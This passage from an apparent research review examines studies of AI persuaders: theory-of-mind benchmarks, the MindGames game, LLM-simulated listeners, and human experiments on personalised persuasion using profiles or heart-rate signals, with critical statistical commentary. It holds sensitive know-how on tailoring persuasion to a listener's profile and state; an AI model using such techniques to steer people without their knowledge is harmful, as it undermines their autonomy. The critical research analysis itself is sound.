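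Here $P_{\text{examples}}(d)$ is the share of the examples with label $d$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If four of the five examples are "unwilling" and the fifth is "hesitant", the system picks "hesitant" only if Qwen3-8B's own probability for it is more than 0.6 higher than for "unwilling". The system chooses strategies in the same way, using ten examples and giving them a weight of 0.7. For beliefs, it puts the examples in the prompt.

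| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 17.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 50.4% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with examples | 72.8% | 54.6% | 39.8% |

The lead over GPT-5 on desires is only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance in a test of 399 turns. The paper's abstract gives the lead on beliefs as 22.80 points, but the published scores differ by 32.80.

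The larger leads probably come largely from learning how these researchers label conversations. In one example, Mary tells John to study online privacy before a job interview. John says he isn't sure it's relevant and that he is mainly focused on digital infrastructure. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-8B without the library all classify him as hesitant, which seems reasonable. But under the labelling rules, "I am not sure" counts as a negative statement, and a first reply with only negative statements is labelled "unwilling". Qwen3-8B got this right with the library because four of its five examples had that label, whereas GPT-5 had neither the examples nor the rules.

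The strategy scores support the same conclusion. "Expression of views" makes up about 30% of the strategy labels in the collection, so a program that always chose it would probably score higher than GPT-5. The examples show Qwen3-8B which labels are common, as well as which ones suit a particular listener. For beliefs, accuracy was almost the same with a library of 100 conversations (51.8%) as with one of 400 (54.6%), as one would expect if the examples mainly teach the model how to phrase its answers.

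The test and the library come from the same GPT-4 conversations and follow the same labelling rules, so they match very closely. A fairer comparison would also give GPT-5 the examples. The researchers say their method needs a model's internal probabilities, which GPT-5 doesn't provide, but the belief step only adds text to the prompt, so it would work with any model.

The labelling was fairly careful. A language model made the first attempt, which was then checked and corrected by people who had passed a qualifying test that 8 of the 23 volunteers failed. The rules also keep an objection on record until the persuader addresses it, which is sensible for tracking a listener. But the conversations come from DailyPersuasion, so Zhang and Zhou's criticism applies to them too.

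### MindGames

In all these tests, the model comments on somebody else's conversation. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) instead has models do the persuading, in a game called MindGames. The game tests whether a model can find out what a listener knows and wants, and then use this to plan what to say.

The persuader has to get the listener to choose one of three proposals. In a game about AI policy, each proposal affects safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener knows only five. The persuader can't lie, and it always loses if it reveals everything. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the listener favours C. The persuader might win by revealing that A speeds up development, which the listener likes, and that C makes AI less safe. But if it also reveals the advantages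 of B, the listener will choose B.

The listener is a program that chooses whichever proposal best fits its assigned values and the facts it has. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information, and emotional appeals have no effect on it. The persuader can see the listener's values and facts in the "revealed" condition but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

A persuader who reveals facts at random will rarely win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two spoil the plan, and the other five make no difference. After $n$ random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

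$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first term is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six picks.

The follow-up study by Moore and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's o3, and then replaced the program with human listeners. In one experiment, the listeners played a role with assigned values and could earn a bonus for choosing well. In another, listeners used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded.

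| Listener | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o1-preview | about 10–20% | 78% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

(The 2025 paper gives inconsistent figures for o1-preview in the hidden condition.)

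Against the program, both models did very well when they could see the listener's knowledge and values, but badly when they had to ask about them. When this information was hidden, o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts on average, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. On its first turn, o1-preview typically revealed more than two facts, before it could know whether they would help.

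People weren't especially good at the game either. Some won every time and others never did, and showing participants the listener's information on screen didn't help. Moore and colleagues suspect that many found the instructions hard to follow, so the participants' 29% is probably a poor measure of how well people read each other in ordinary conversation.

Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that o1-preview could use the answers to its questions but didn't ask enough of them. When it saw an example of a well-played game, it won 60% of the time, even with the listener's information hidden. When it had to choose at every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80%. Each result comes from only 20 games. Other models gained less. DeepSeek-R1 improved only when it had to make the choice at every turn, and models without reasoning training asked more questions but didn't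 win more often. The researchers think the problem is more serious, and that o1-preview and o3 lack a causal understanding of other minds and rely on associations instead. They accept that poor multi-step planning could also explain o3's failure.

### Persuading people without asking

With human listeners, o3 no longer needed to ask questions to persuade them. When the listeners had assigned values that o3 couldn't see, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still persuaded 51% of the listeners. That wasn't significantly more than the 34% for human persuaders (p = 0.10). In the revealed condition, where o3 could see the values, it did significantly better than human persuaders in both experiments. Oddly, it also asked more questions there (2.2 per game with assigned values).

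The researchers also worked out what the program would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 and the human persuaders would each have persuaded it only 2% of the time. Most of the persuasion therefore didn't depend on finding the two necessary facts.

This doesn't mean that o3 tricked people or ignored what they said. Human listeners volunteered information, so o3 could learn about them without asking. In 20% of games, the listener and the program chose different proposals that looked equally good on the facts they had. The program always keeps its original choice in a tie, whereas a person may go along with the persuader because they lose nothing by it. In another 19%, the listener chose a better proposal than the program would have, and listeners never chose a worse one. Part of the gap is therefore due to how the program handles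 ties, and the rest may come from o3's arguments or the number of facts it gave. It revealed 4.4 facts per game, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders.

The difference between the hidden and revealed conditions also measures how much knowing the listener adds. For o3, it was 15 points with assigned values, which was not significant, and 51 points when people used their own values. The larger figure is fragile because it comes from 23 hidden games and 18 revealed ones and was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. The game is also designed so that the right message depends on the listener, which may rarely be true of real arguments.

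Those exclusions show how hard it can be to build an accurate profile. The researchers dropped a game if the listener's first choice, before any persuasion, didn't match their values. When people used their own values, this removed 224 of the 370 completed games. The survey predicted the first choice in only 39% of the 370, barely better than a random pick among the three proposals. The game probably confused some listeners, since about half of those with assigned values also made the wrong first choice. Still, the 94% success rate applies only to people whose survey answers matched their first choice.

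### What a test score says about persuasion

The results for o3 show that a model can fail a demanding test of theory of mind and still be good at persuading people. But one model isn't enough to tell whether the two abilities are correlated. That would require theory-of-mind scores for a range of models and a measure of how much each one persuades human listeners, and none of these studies has both.

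In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, six volunteers talked to GPT-5 and to Qwen3-8B equipped with a library of examples, and five linguistics students judged the conversations. The students rated Qwen3-8B more persuasive in 43% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 26%, with the rest tied. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step, Qwen3-8B still led, but by 43% to 36%. The researchers conclude that reading listeners better leads directly to better persuasion. But the students judged how persuasive the messages looked, and nobody measured whether the volunteers changed their minds.

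Such judgements can be misleading even with simulated listeners. When Zhang and Zhou had GPT-4o play the listener, GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4o's messages as slightly more persuasive than its own (8.06 out of 10 versus 7.87). Yet GPT-4o fully persuaded the listener in 13% of conversations, compared with 15% for GPT-3.5.

A persuader may not need a high score on these tests, since ToMAP did almost as well with rough predictions of the listener's attitudes as with the true ones. Asking good questions may be easier to teach than the MindGames results suggest, since the persuader that Liu and colleagues trained usually opened with one.

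GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models with scores on any of these tests, and their scores come from the benchmark whose labels they had no chance to learn. The newest model tested on MindGames is a version of o3 from April 2025. It did no better than o1-preview when it had to ask questions, but later models may have learned to ask them.

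## Whether simulated listeners behave like people

Much of the evidence that a persuader gains from tracking its listener comes from conversations in which a language model played the listener, as it did for ToMAP, Zeng's donation system and the persuader that Liu and colleagues trained. Such evidence is cheap to collect, but it is useful only if simulated listeners react to arguments roughly as people do. Otherwise, the persuaders may have learned to exploit the language model's quirks.

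### Pushovers and stubborn listeners

Language models are trained to be helpful, so they may concede too easily when they simulate listeners. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that models playing users are more predictable and cooperative than real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on tasks where an AI agent helps a user. The simulators created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates. These tasks didn't involve persuasion, where an overly agreeable listener would presumably distort the results even more.

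In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether language models are persuaded by the same replies as people. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. The best, GPT-5.5, matched the real poster about 59% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o mini, about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

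The models differed in how easily they were persuaded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of those that had succeeded. The prompt also made a big difference. When Gemini predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it accepted only 17% of the failed replies but rejected 76% of the successful ones. Its overall accuracy barely changed, so a designer can make a simulated listener harder to persuade without making its reactions match a real person's more closely.

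Low agreement with individual posters isn't conclusive evidence that the models behave unlike people, since they had only the post to work from and another person might not do much better. The difference in which replies persuaded people and models is stronger evidence. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while the models were persuaded more often when it stayed close to the post's wording. Confident language helped with people but not with models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of simulated ones, although there were only about 60 such replies. A persuader trained on simulated listeners like these might learn to repeat their wording and avoid emotional appeals, and so do worse with people.

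Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. This weakens a common defence of simulated training, which is that the persuader also works on language models it wasn't trained with. Such a persuader has learned more than the quirks of a single model, but it may still rely on quirks that language models share and people don't.

### Personas that are too easy to read

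A simulated listener can also express its personality more plainly than real people do. Its persona is usually written into the prompt with an instruction to stay in character, so the persona's job and values may be stated outright in its replies, and its reactions may match the description exactly.

In the first section's two-type example, simulated listeners could make tracking look much more useful than it is. Suppose a persuader can identify a real listener's type with 60% accuracy, so that tracking it raises the persuasion rate by 1.5 percentage points. If simulated listeners reveal their type so clearly that accuracy rises to 95%, the gain is 6.75 points. Simulated listeners may also respond too strongly to the matching appeal. If it persuades 80% of them and the other appeal persuades 30%, the gain at the same accuracy is 22.5 points, fifteen times the gain with real people.

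Liu and colleagues deliberately built differences of this kind into their simulated listeners. Each listener resists for one of four reasons: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. Under the listeners' instructions, the persuader needs a different approach for each kind of resistance. For example, a listener who dislikes pressure resists a pushy message however good its argument is. Listeners also become permanently resistant to a strategy if the persuader uses it more than twice without progress.

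The researchers based these mechanisms on psychology but chose details such as the repetition limit themselves. The simulated listener is probably more realistic than one that simply agrees, since its belief falls as well as rises during the conversations. But a simulation can't show how often people need different arguments if its designers assumed the answer when they built it.

### A simulated listener with explicit beliefs

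*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated listeners with records of people changing their minds. In its framework, PersuasionTrace, people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before a conversation, after each of the persuader's messages and at the end. The researchers collected 255 such conversations, with GPT-5 as the persuader in the main experiments.

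Researchers used a clustering method to sort 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved only about 4 points towards GPT-5's position on average. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The researchers had set the method to find two groups, so these may just be two halves of a continuous range.

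Their simulated listener is a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change to one can change the others. For the social media claim, the network includes the belief that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens attention spans. Language models wrote the beliefs and supplied the probabilities linking them, so the links don't come from the human data.

At each turn, GPT-5.4 mini splits the persuader's message into at most five arguments and scores each one. The program then calculates how strongly an argument affects a particular belief:

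$$f = \frac{\phi}{3}\, r$$

Here $r$ is the argument's relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1, and $\phi$ is its force, which depends on its use of logic, emotion and authority and on how susceptible this listener is to each. The direction of the argument, $u$, runs from −1 (against) to 1 (for). In the simplest case, the program multiplies the odds that the listener holds the belief by

$$LR = \begin{cases} 1 + fu & \text{if } u > 0 \\[1ex] \dfrac{1}{1 + f|u|} & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

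and leaves them unchanged if $u$ is 0. Suppose an argument has a force of 0.9, full relevance and a direction of 0.8. Then $f$ is 0.3, the odds rise by a factor of 1.24, and a listener who was undecided at 50% moves to about 55%. The change spreads to related beliefs, and GPT-5.4 mini writes a reply that fits the new state.

### How human the listener is

GPT-5.4 rated how human each kind of listener seemed, using 50 conversations of each kind and the listener's belief ratings. The Bayesian listener scored 81.3 out of 100, compared with 80.0 for real people. A language model that was simply asked to play the participant scored 64.7, and one that also had the related beliefs in its prompt scored 64.2. The paper takes the 50 human conversations from a group that it lists as having only 32. Because a language model did the rating, the scores measure how human the listeners seem to GPT-5.4. They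 don't show whether a listener is persuaded by the same arguments as a real person.

Human judges have the same limitation, because they also judge how a conversation looks. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), three annotators tried to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They chose "human" 48% of the time, "simulator" 32% and "cannot identify" 20%, but these totals don't show how often they were right.

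Moore and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on how human the simulated listeners seem. They started each listener with a real participant's beliefs and measured how far its later beliefs were from those of people who had started out similarly. The Bayesian listener's large lead in human-likeness almost disappeared on this test, where its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for both prompted models.

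Using one real person to predict another gave a larger error, 0.151. People vary, so a listener that always behaves like the average person will usually be closer to a given individual than another individual is. The simulations' smaller error therefore doesn't show that they are more humanlike than real people. The researchers treat the result as a pilot because the gaps are small and all the data concern one claim.

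The Bayesian listener did much better in tests for obvious faults. One test compared how far listeners moved when GPT-5 argued for a claim and against it. A prompted listener that began with 1% agreement that felons should regain the vote ended at 93%. When it began at 99% and GPT-5 argued the other side, it didn't move. Across all claims, the average difference in movement between the two directions was 0.08 for the Bayesian listener, 0.15 for the plain prompted one and 0.24 for the one with beliefs in its prompt.

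Another test used a "naive" persuader that did nothing at each turn but repeat that the claim was true, or that it was false. Both prompted listeners moved further in response to it than to GPT-5's arguments. The researchers then ranked the naive persuader against five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It came second with the plain prompted listener, first with the one that had beliefs in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian listener.

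The Bayesian listener resists bare assertions partly by design, because the scoring rules don't count them as logic and so give them little force. Still, repeating the same sentence four times would surely not persuade most people. A persuader trained on the prompted listeners could learn to repeat itself instead of arguing.

The Bayesian listeners may nevertheless exaggerate the value of tracking. Each has a persona that responds only to logic, only to emotion or only to authority. The researchers instruct it to acknowledge a style it likes and push back against one it doesn't, so a single reply could reveal its persona.

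The human data give little support for such distinct types. Appeals to the speaker's credibility were associated with less persuasion in 32 of the new conversations and in 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' experiment. But this is an average across listeners, so it doesn't show that some people respond to authority and others to logic.

### Personas and persuasion in Ψ-Bench

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on persuading simulated listeners, each with a persona, in 500 debates from ChangeMyView, 90 counselling sessions and 100 everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. For the debates, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes each persona from the topics a real poster reads about and statistics on their writing style, and fills any gaps with plausible details. For the other two settings, it adapts personas from an existing collection.

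DeepSeek-V3.2 also plays the listener. Because language models are "overly easy to influence", the researchers add a line to each persona to make it more resistant. In debates, the line describes the person as holding their ground firmly and not easily accepting other views. Gemini's results in the ChangeMyView study suggest that such instructions can make a listener harder to persuade without making it more realistic.

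The persuader doesn't see the persona. After three rounds, DeepSeek-V3.2 reads the conversation and the persona, and gives separate scores from 1 to 9 for the quality of the persuader's messages, how well they were tailored, and their effect on the listener. The effect score depends on the listener's replies, so good writing alone shouldn't be enough for a high score. In debates, for example, Grok 4 Fast scored 7.84 for quality but 4.57 for effect. The table gives effect scores for six of the ten models tested.

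| Persuader | Debates | Counselling | Requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.12 | 5.37 | 5.88 | 5.79 |
| Qwen3-80B | 4.20 | 6.10 | 5.85 | 5.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 5.71 | 6.04 | 3.92 | 5.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.89 | 5.77 | 3.66 | 5.11 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.57 | 4.94 | 3.05 | 4.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.51 | 4.53 | 4.12 | 4.05 |

GPT-5.1 had the best average score but was middling at counselling. The averages are hard to interpret because the scales differ. In counselling, a score of 1 already means the client has decided to try the advice, while for requests it means the friend isn't very willing to help.

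Showing persuaders the listener's profile raised their effect scores by an average of 18%. For two of the models, the researchers also tested profiles that a small trained model guessed from the conversation and, as a control, the profile least similar to the listener's.

| Profile given to the persuader | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| Wrong profile | 3.74 | 4.56 |
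| Guessed from the conversation | 4.26 | 5.05 |
| True profile | 4.80 | 5.30 |

A wrong profile gave little or no benefit on average, so the profile's accuracy affects how these simulated listeners respond. In debates, however, a wrong profile raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 4.81 to 5.17, about a third of the gain from the true profile. Some of this increase may come from the instruction to adapt to the listener, which accompanied every profile.

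For DeepSeek-V3.2, the guessed profiles gave about 70% of the benefit of the true ones. Yet they scored only about 51 out of 100 for similarity to the true profiles, compared with 46 for the deliberately wrong ones. Han and colleagues suggest that a persuader needs only the details relevant to the conversation. That is plausible, but the similarity score may also be a poor measure of accuracy.

The 18% gain may depend on how plainly the simulated listeners express their backgrounds, which the researchers instruct them to reflect consistently. In one debate about the meaning of life, the listener mentions being a lab technician, and GPT-5.1 appeals to what lab technicians know about testing models against data. The listener agrees that someone who works with data all day "should know better", but a real technician might have found the appeal patronising.

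The researchers compared their simulated listeners with people on a small scale. Five annotators described themselves and debated a language model in 50 conversations, and simulated listeners with the same self-descriptions debated the same model. The average effect scores were close, at 4.94 with people and 4.77 with simulations, and the paired scores correlated at 0.45. These results are encouraging, but the correlation could arise even if the personas contributed nothing, because some topics are easier to argue than others. The comparison also didn't test whether giving the persuader a profile helps with people, so the 18% gain has been shown only in simulations.

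### From simulated listeners to people

The obvious experiment is to train two persuaders on simulated listeners, one with a listener model and one without, and then have each talk to people. No published study appears to have done this. Moore and colleagues leave to future research whether persuaders that do well in simulation also persuade people.

The wildfire system DiPS comes closest. Zhang and colleagues tested DiPS, a plain language model and a language model that retrieved examples from earlier dialogues, using both simulated residents and people playing residents. The table shows how often each system persuaded residents to evacuate, averaged across nine characters.

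| Persuader | Simulated residents | People playing residents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 81% | 74% |
| Language model with examples | 78% | 68% |
| DiPS | 63% | 79% |
| All three | 74% | 74% |

The simulation predicted the overall success rate exactly but ranked the systems incorrectly. DiPS came last in simulation and first with people. It failed in all three conversations with a simulated resident called Mary but persuaded seven of the eight people who played her. Comparing only average scores would not have revealed this error, and researchers relying on the simulation would have discarded DiPS.

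The reversal could be chance, since this comparison had only 27 simulated conversations and 54 human ones per system. Counting every human conversation equally, DiPS persuaded 44 people and the plain model 42. The participants were also playing assigned characters and faced no real fire.

DiPS learned from earlier dialogues, whereas ToMAP learned by trial and error against a simulated listener. The DiPS results therefore show that simulated listeners can give a wrong estimate of how well a persuader works, but not what happens when the persuader has been trained to persuade a simulated listener.

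## Why the experiments with people disagree

A benefit found with simulated listeners may not appear with real people. According to Noels and colleagues, Doudkin and colleagues used simulated users to predict that personalised chatbots would make people behave in greener ways, but real participants' behaviour did not change significantly. Other experiments with real people found gains from personalisation, some of them large.

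Part of this disagreement comes from careless reporting of earlier results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to "a consensus on the decisive role of personalization" and cites the 81.2% from Salvi and colleagues' debates as the gain over a persuader without personal data. That figure is the gain over human debaters when GPT-4 had personal data. The gain over GPT-4 without the data was smaller and statistically uncertain.

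The experiments also differ in design. For example, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested short donation appeals. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), an AI advised people about stocks. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot was given its listeners' heart rates.

| Study | Format | What the persuader knew | Compared with | Outcome | Gain |
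|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | One advertisement | One or more attributes | Best general advertisement | Attitude | Yes |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One message | Demographics and politics | Generic message, wrong profile | Attitude | None clear |
| Simchon and colleagues | One advertisement | Openness | Mismatched advertisement | Ratings | Very small |
| Matz and colleagues, studies 1–3 | One message | Psychological profile | Mismatched message | Ratings, stated spending | Mostly in ratings |
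| Matz and colleagues, study 4 | One advertisement | One personality trait | Untested generic draft | Ratings, stated spending | For one of two products |
| Caffier and colleagues, study 1 | One post per charity | Demographics, politics, religion | Generic post, wrong profile | Donations, ratings | None clear |
| Caffier and colleagues, study 2 | One post per charity | Demographics, politics, religion | Generic post, wrong profile | Donations, ratings | In donations |
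| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Demographics and politics | Same model, no profile | Attitude | Uncertain |
| Timm and colleagues | Debate | Demographics and personality | Same model, no profile | Attitude | Uncertain |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Mostly conversation | Opinion, reasons, demographics | Same model, no profile | Attitude | Small |
| Rahman and colleagues | Conversation | Demographics and values | Same model and evidence, no profile | Ranking of stocks | Large |
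| Wei and colleagues | Conversation | Heart rate and pupil size | Same model, no signals | Ratings, attitude | Yes |

No single column of the table explains why the results differ. Conversations produced both large and small gains, and so did demographic profiles. The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing two rows rarely shows which difference mattered. But every study that compared a matching message only with a mismatched one found some gain. The donation experiments show why that comparison can mislead.

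### Correct and false profiles in donation appeals

Caffier and colleagues showed each participant six social media posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one written for the participant's own profile and one written for a false profile.

The profiles covered age group, gender, political leaning and whether the person was religious. The false profile reversed all four, so an older, right-leaning, religious man would see a post written for a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman. The researchers didn't tell participants who had written the posts or that some were personalised. Participants divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities, marked whether they liked each post, and rated how persuasive it was.

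The first study had 658 participants, and 16 students with training in behavioural science wrote the human posts. The second had 642 participants and reused GPT-4.5's posts, but 164 members of the public wrote the human ones, with a $10 bonus for the ten most successful writers. These members of the public each wrote personalised posts only for their own demographic group.

In Study 1, correct profiles did not significantly raise donations above the generic level, and false profiles did worst. In Study 2, posts with a correct profile received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts with a false profile. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent. The gain doesn't show that personalisation makes people more generous overall, because the charities were competing for the same 10 cents.

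### Why only Study 2 found a gain

Caffier and colleagues think correct profiles worked better in Study 2 because the human writers knew their readers. Writing for people like yourself is surely easier than writing for several groups you don't belong to. If this were the whole explanation, the gain should come mainly from the human posts, since GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies. But the researchers found no significant evidence that a profile's effect on donations depended on who wrote the post.

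The researchers in Study 2 also asked people writing personalised posts, but not those writing generic ones, to think about what would convince them to donate. That advice might improve a post for any reader. On a scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), human posts scored 0.43 with a correct profile, 0.41 with a false one and 0.34 with none. Most of the gain therefore appeared even when the post was meant for somebody completely different.

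The two studies may not disagree. Posts with a correct profile received a larger share of the money donors gave than posts with a false one, by 3.8 percentage points in Study 1 and 8.3 in Study 2. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference between the two gaps. Even if a correct profile helps as much as Study 2 suggests, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the gain over generic posts about a quarter of the time.

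### Why false profiles did harm

Caffier and colleagues suggest that a post clearly meant for someone else can seem less relevant than one meant for nobody in particular. This fits the finding that false profiles lowered the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts but not those of human posts. GPT-4.5 may have made the intended reader more obvious, so that a mismatch was easier to notice. In Study 1, however, the effect of a false profile on donations was no different for GPT-4.5's posts than for human ones, although the researchers write that it did more harm to GPT-4.5's.

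A real campaign's mistakes would probably do it less harm, because it might get a voter's religion wrong but would rarely get age, gender, politics and religion all wrong at once. The experiment shows what happens with the worst possible profile, so we can't tell from it how accurate a profile must be to be better than none.

A false profile is also a poor substitute for a generic control, because comparing correct with false profiles counts the harm from the false one as part of the gain, as in the first section's invented example. In Study 2, participants rated GPT-4.5's posts 4.93 out of 7 with a correct profile, 4.94 with none and 4.55 with a false one. Without the generic posts, the 0.38-point difference between correct and false profiles would have looked like a gain from personalisation, when all of it was harm from the false profile.

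Donations in the same study show the opposite. Posts tailored to a correct profile drew donations that were higher by 2.7% of the bonus than posts tailored to a false profile, and higher by 2.6% than generic posts. Leaving out the generic control can therefore cause an error anywhere from negligible to as large as the entire effect, and nobody can tell which without running that control.

### How much the generic persuader can say

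Rahman and colleagues found one of the largest gains in the table. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, talk to GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that could defensibly be ranked in any order. They assigned GPT-5.4 the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of the participant's own, and it argued for its assigned ranking throughout.

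In half of the conversations, GPT-5.4 received the person's demographic details and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about their life, such as their job or income. Of the participants in these conversations, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. They also moved further towards GPT-5.4's ranking, by 1.48 points compared with 0.98, on a measure that goes up to 4.

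The generic version was in some ways a strong control, because it had the person's first ranking and their reasons for it. But both versions had to follow the same six-step script and could use only the figures and arguments already shown on the screen. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the profile, but it stops the generic version from supplying a lot of new facts, which is what language models do best in political conversations.

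Other experiments with promising results had similar limits. Salvi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one or two sentences at a time, and Wei and colleagues also limited their chatbot to two sentences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the models could present dozens of claims, and personalisation added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Personal details may matter more when a persuader has little else to offer. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear gain from personalisation with messages of only 200 words, so the pattern isn't consistent. An experiment could test the idea by varying both the profile and the number of facts the model may use.

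Rahman and colleagues did not include a wrong-profile control, which would have helped explain the gain. Some listeners might respond to any adviser who shows an interest in their life, even if the details don't make the argument more relevant. If a version with somebody else's values but the listener's own job and income did equally well, the values would not be responsible for the gain.

### Results that depend on the outcome

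The result of the same experiment depends on what one measures. Besides ranking the stocks, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each one. The gap between the ratings of GPT-5.4's first and last choices widened by 27.6 points with the profile and 27.4 without it. So the profile changed how people ranked the stocks but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest. Since the stocks were close to begin with, a small effect may have been enough to swap two of them in the ranking.

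A researcher who collected only ratings of the adviser's quality would also have concluded that the profile had no effect. People who got personalised arguments did not find GPT-5.4 more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, although they reported being more influenced by it.

In the donation experiments, rated persuasiveness only roughly predicted giving, with a correlation of 0.34 in Study 1 and 0.38 in Study 2. This is a reason to be cautious about the experiments with personality-matched advertisements, most of which relied on ratings or on what people said they would spend.

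### A chatbot that monitored heart rate and pupil size

All the profiles described so far were complete before the persuader began. Wei and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 Turbo new information about the listener at every turn, so their study is a rare test of state tracking with real people.

The 24 participants were recruited through a university, and 17 took part in Mandarin. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. In two conversations, the system sent GPT-4 Turbo the person's resting averages and how much both measures had varied since its last message. It also instructed the model to work out the listener's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received neither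 the signals nor these instructions.

Participants had their first two conversations, one in which the chatbot had the signals and one in which it didn't, before they knew it could use them. They rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the researchers told them this, the difference in the last two conversations was only 0.33 points.

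Giving the chatbot the signals raised its persuasiveness ratings more than it changed people's attitudes. Across all four conversations, ratings rose by an average of about 0.9 points, while attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and 12 of 46 without. One participant said the chatbot's points were valid but hadn't changed a strong opinion.

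These effects are large, but they don't show that GPT-4 Turbo interpreted its listeners' reactions correctly. A racing heart might mean anger, interest or discomfort from wearing a headset, and the researchers don't claim that the model could tell these apart. They did check that the signals affected its replies. In a preliminary test, judges noticed the model adapting to emotion in 99.6% of cases when it had both signals and instructions, but in only 15.1% when it had the instructions alone.

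The signals also changed the chatbot's style, perhaps regardless of what they showed about the listener. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. People may have found statements more convincing than repeated questions. The experiment had no control in which the chatbot received the same instructions but another person's heart rate. If that chatbot were equally persuasive, the gain would come from the change in style rather than from tracking the listener's state.

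### How many people an experiment needs

Even perfectly designed experiments would disagree if they were too small. Suppose a generic persuader convinces a share $p_1$ of listeners and one with a profile convinces $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at p < 0.05, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the generic persuader convinces 50%, detecting a gain of 7.5 percentage points takes about 700 people per arm. In the first section's invented example, that was the gain from perfect knowledge of the listener's type. A classifier with 70% accuracy gained only 3 points, which would take about 4,400 people per arm to detect.

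Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each arm. With arms of that size and a yes-or-no outcome, a true gain of 7.5 points would be significant only about a quarter of the time. If four teams ran the same experiment, typically one would report that personalisation works and three would report no significant effect. A reviewer might then look for differences in method to explain the disagreement, even though the methods were identical.

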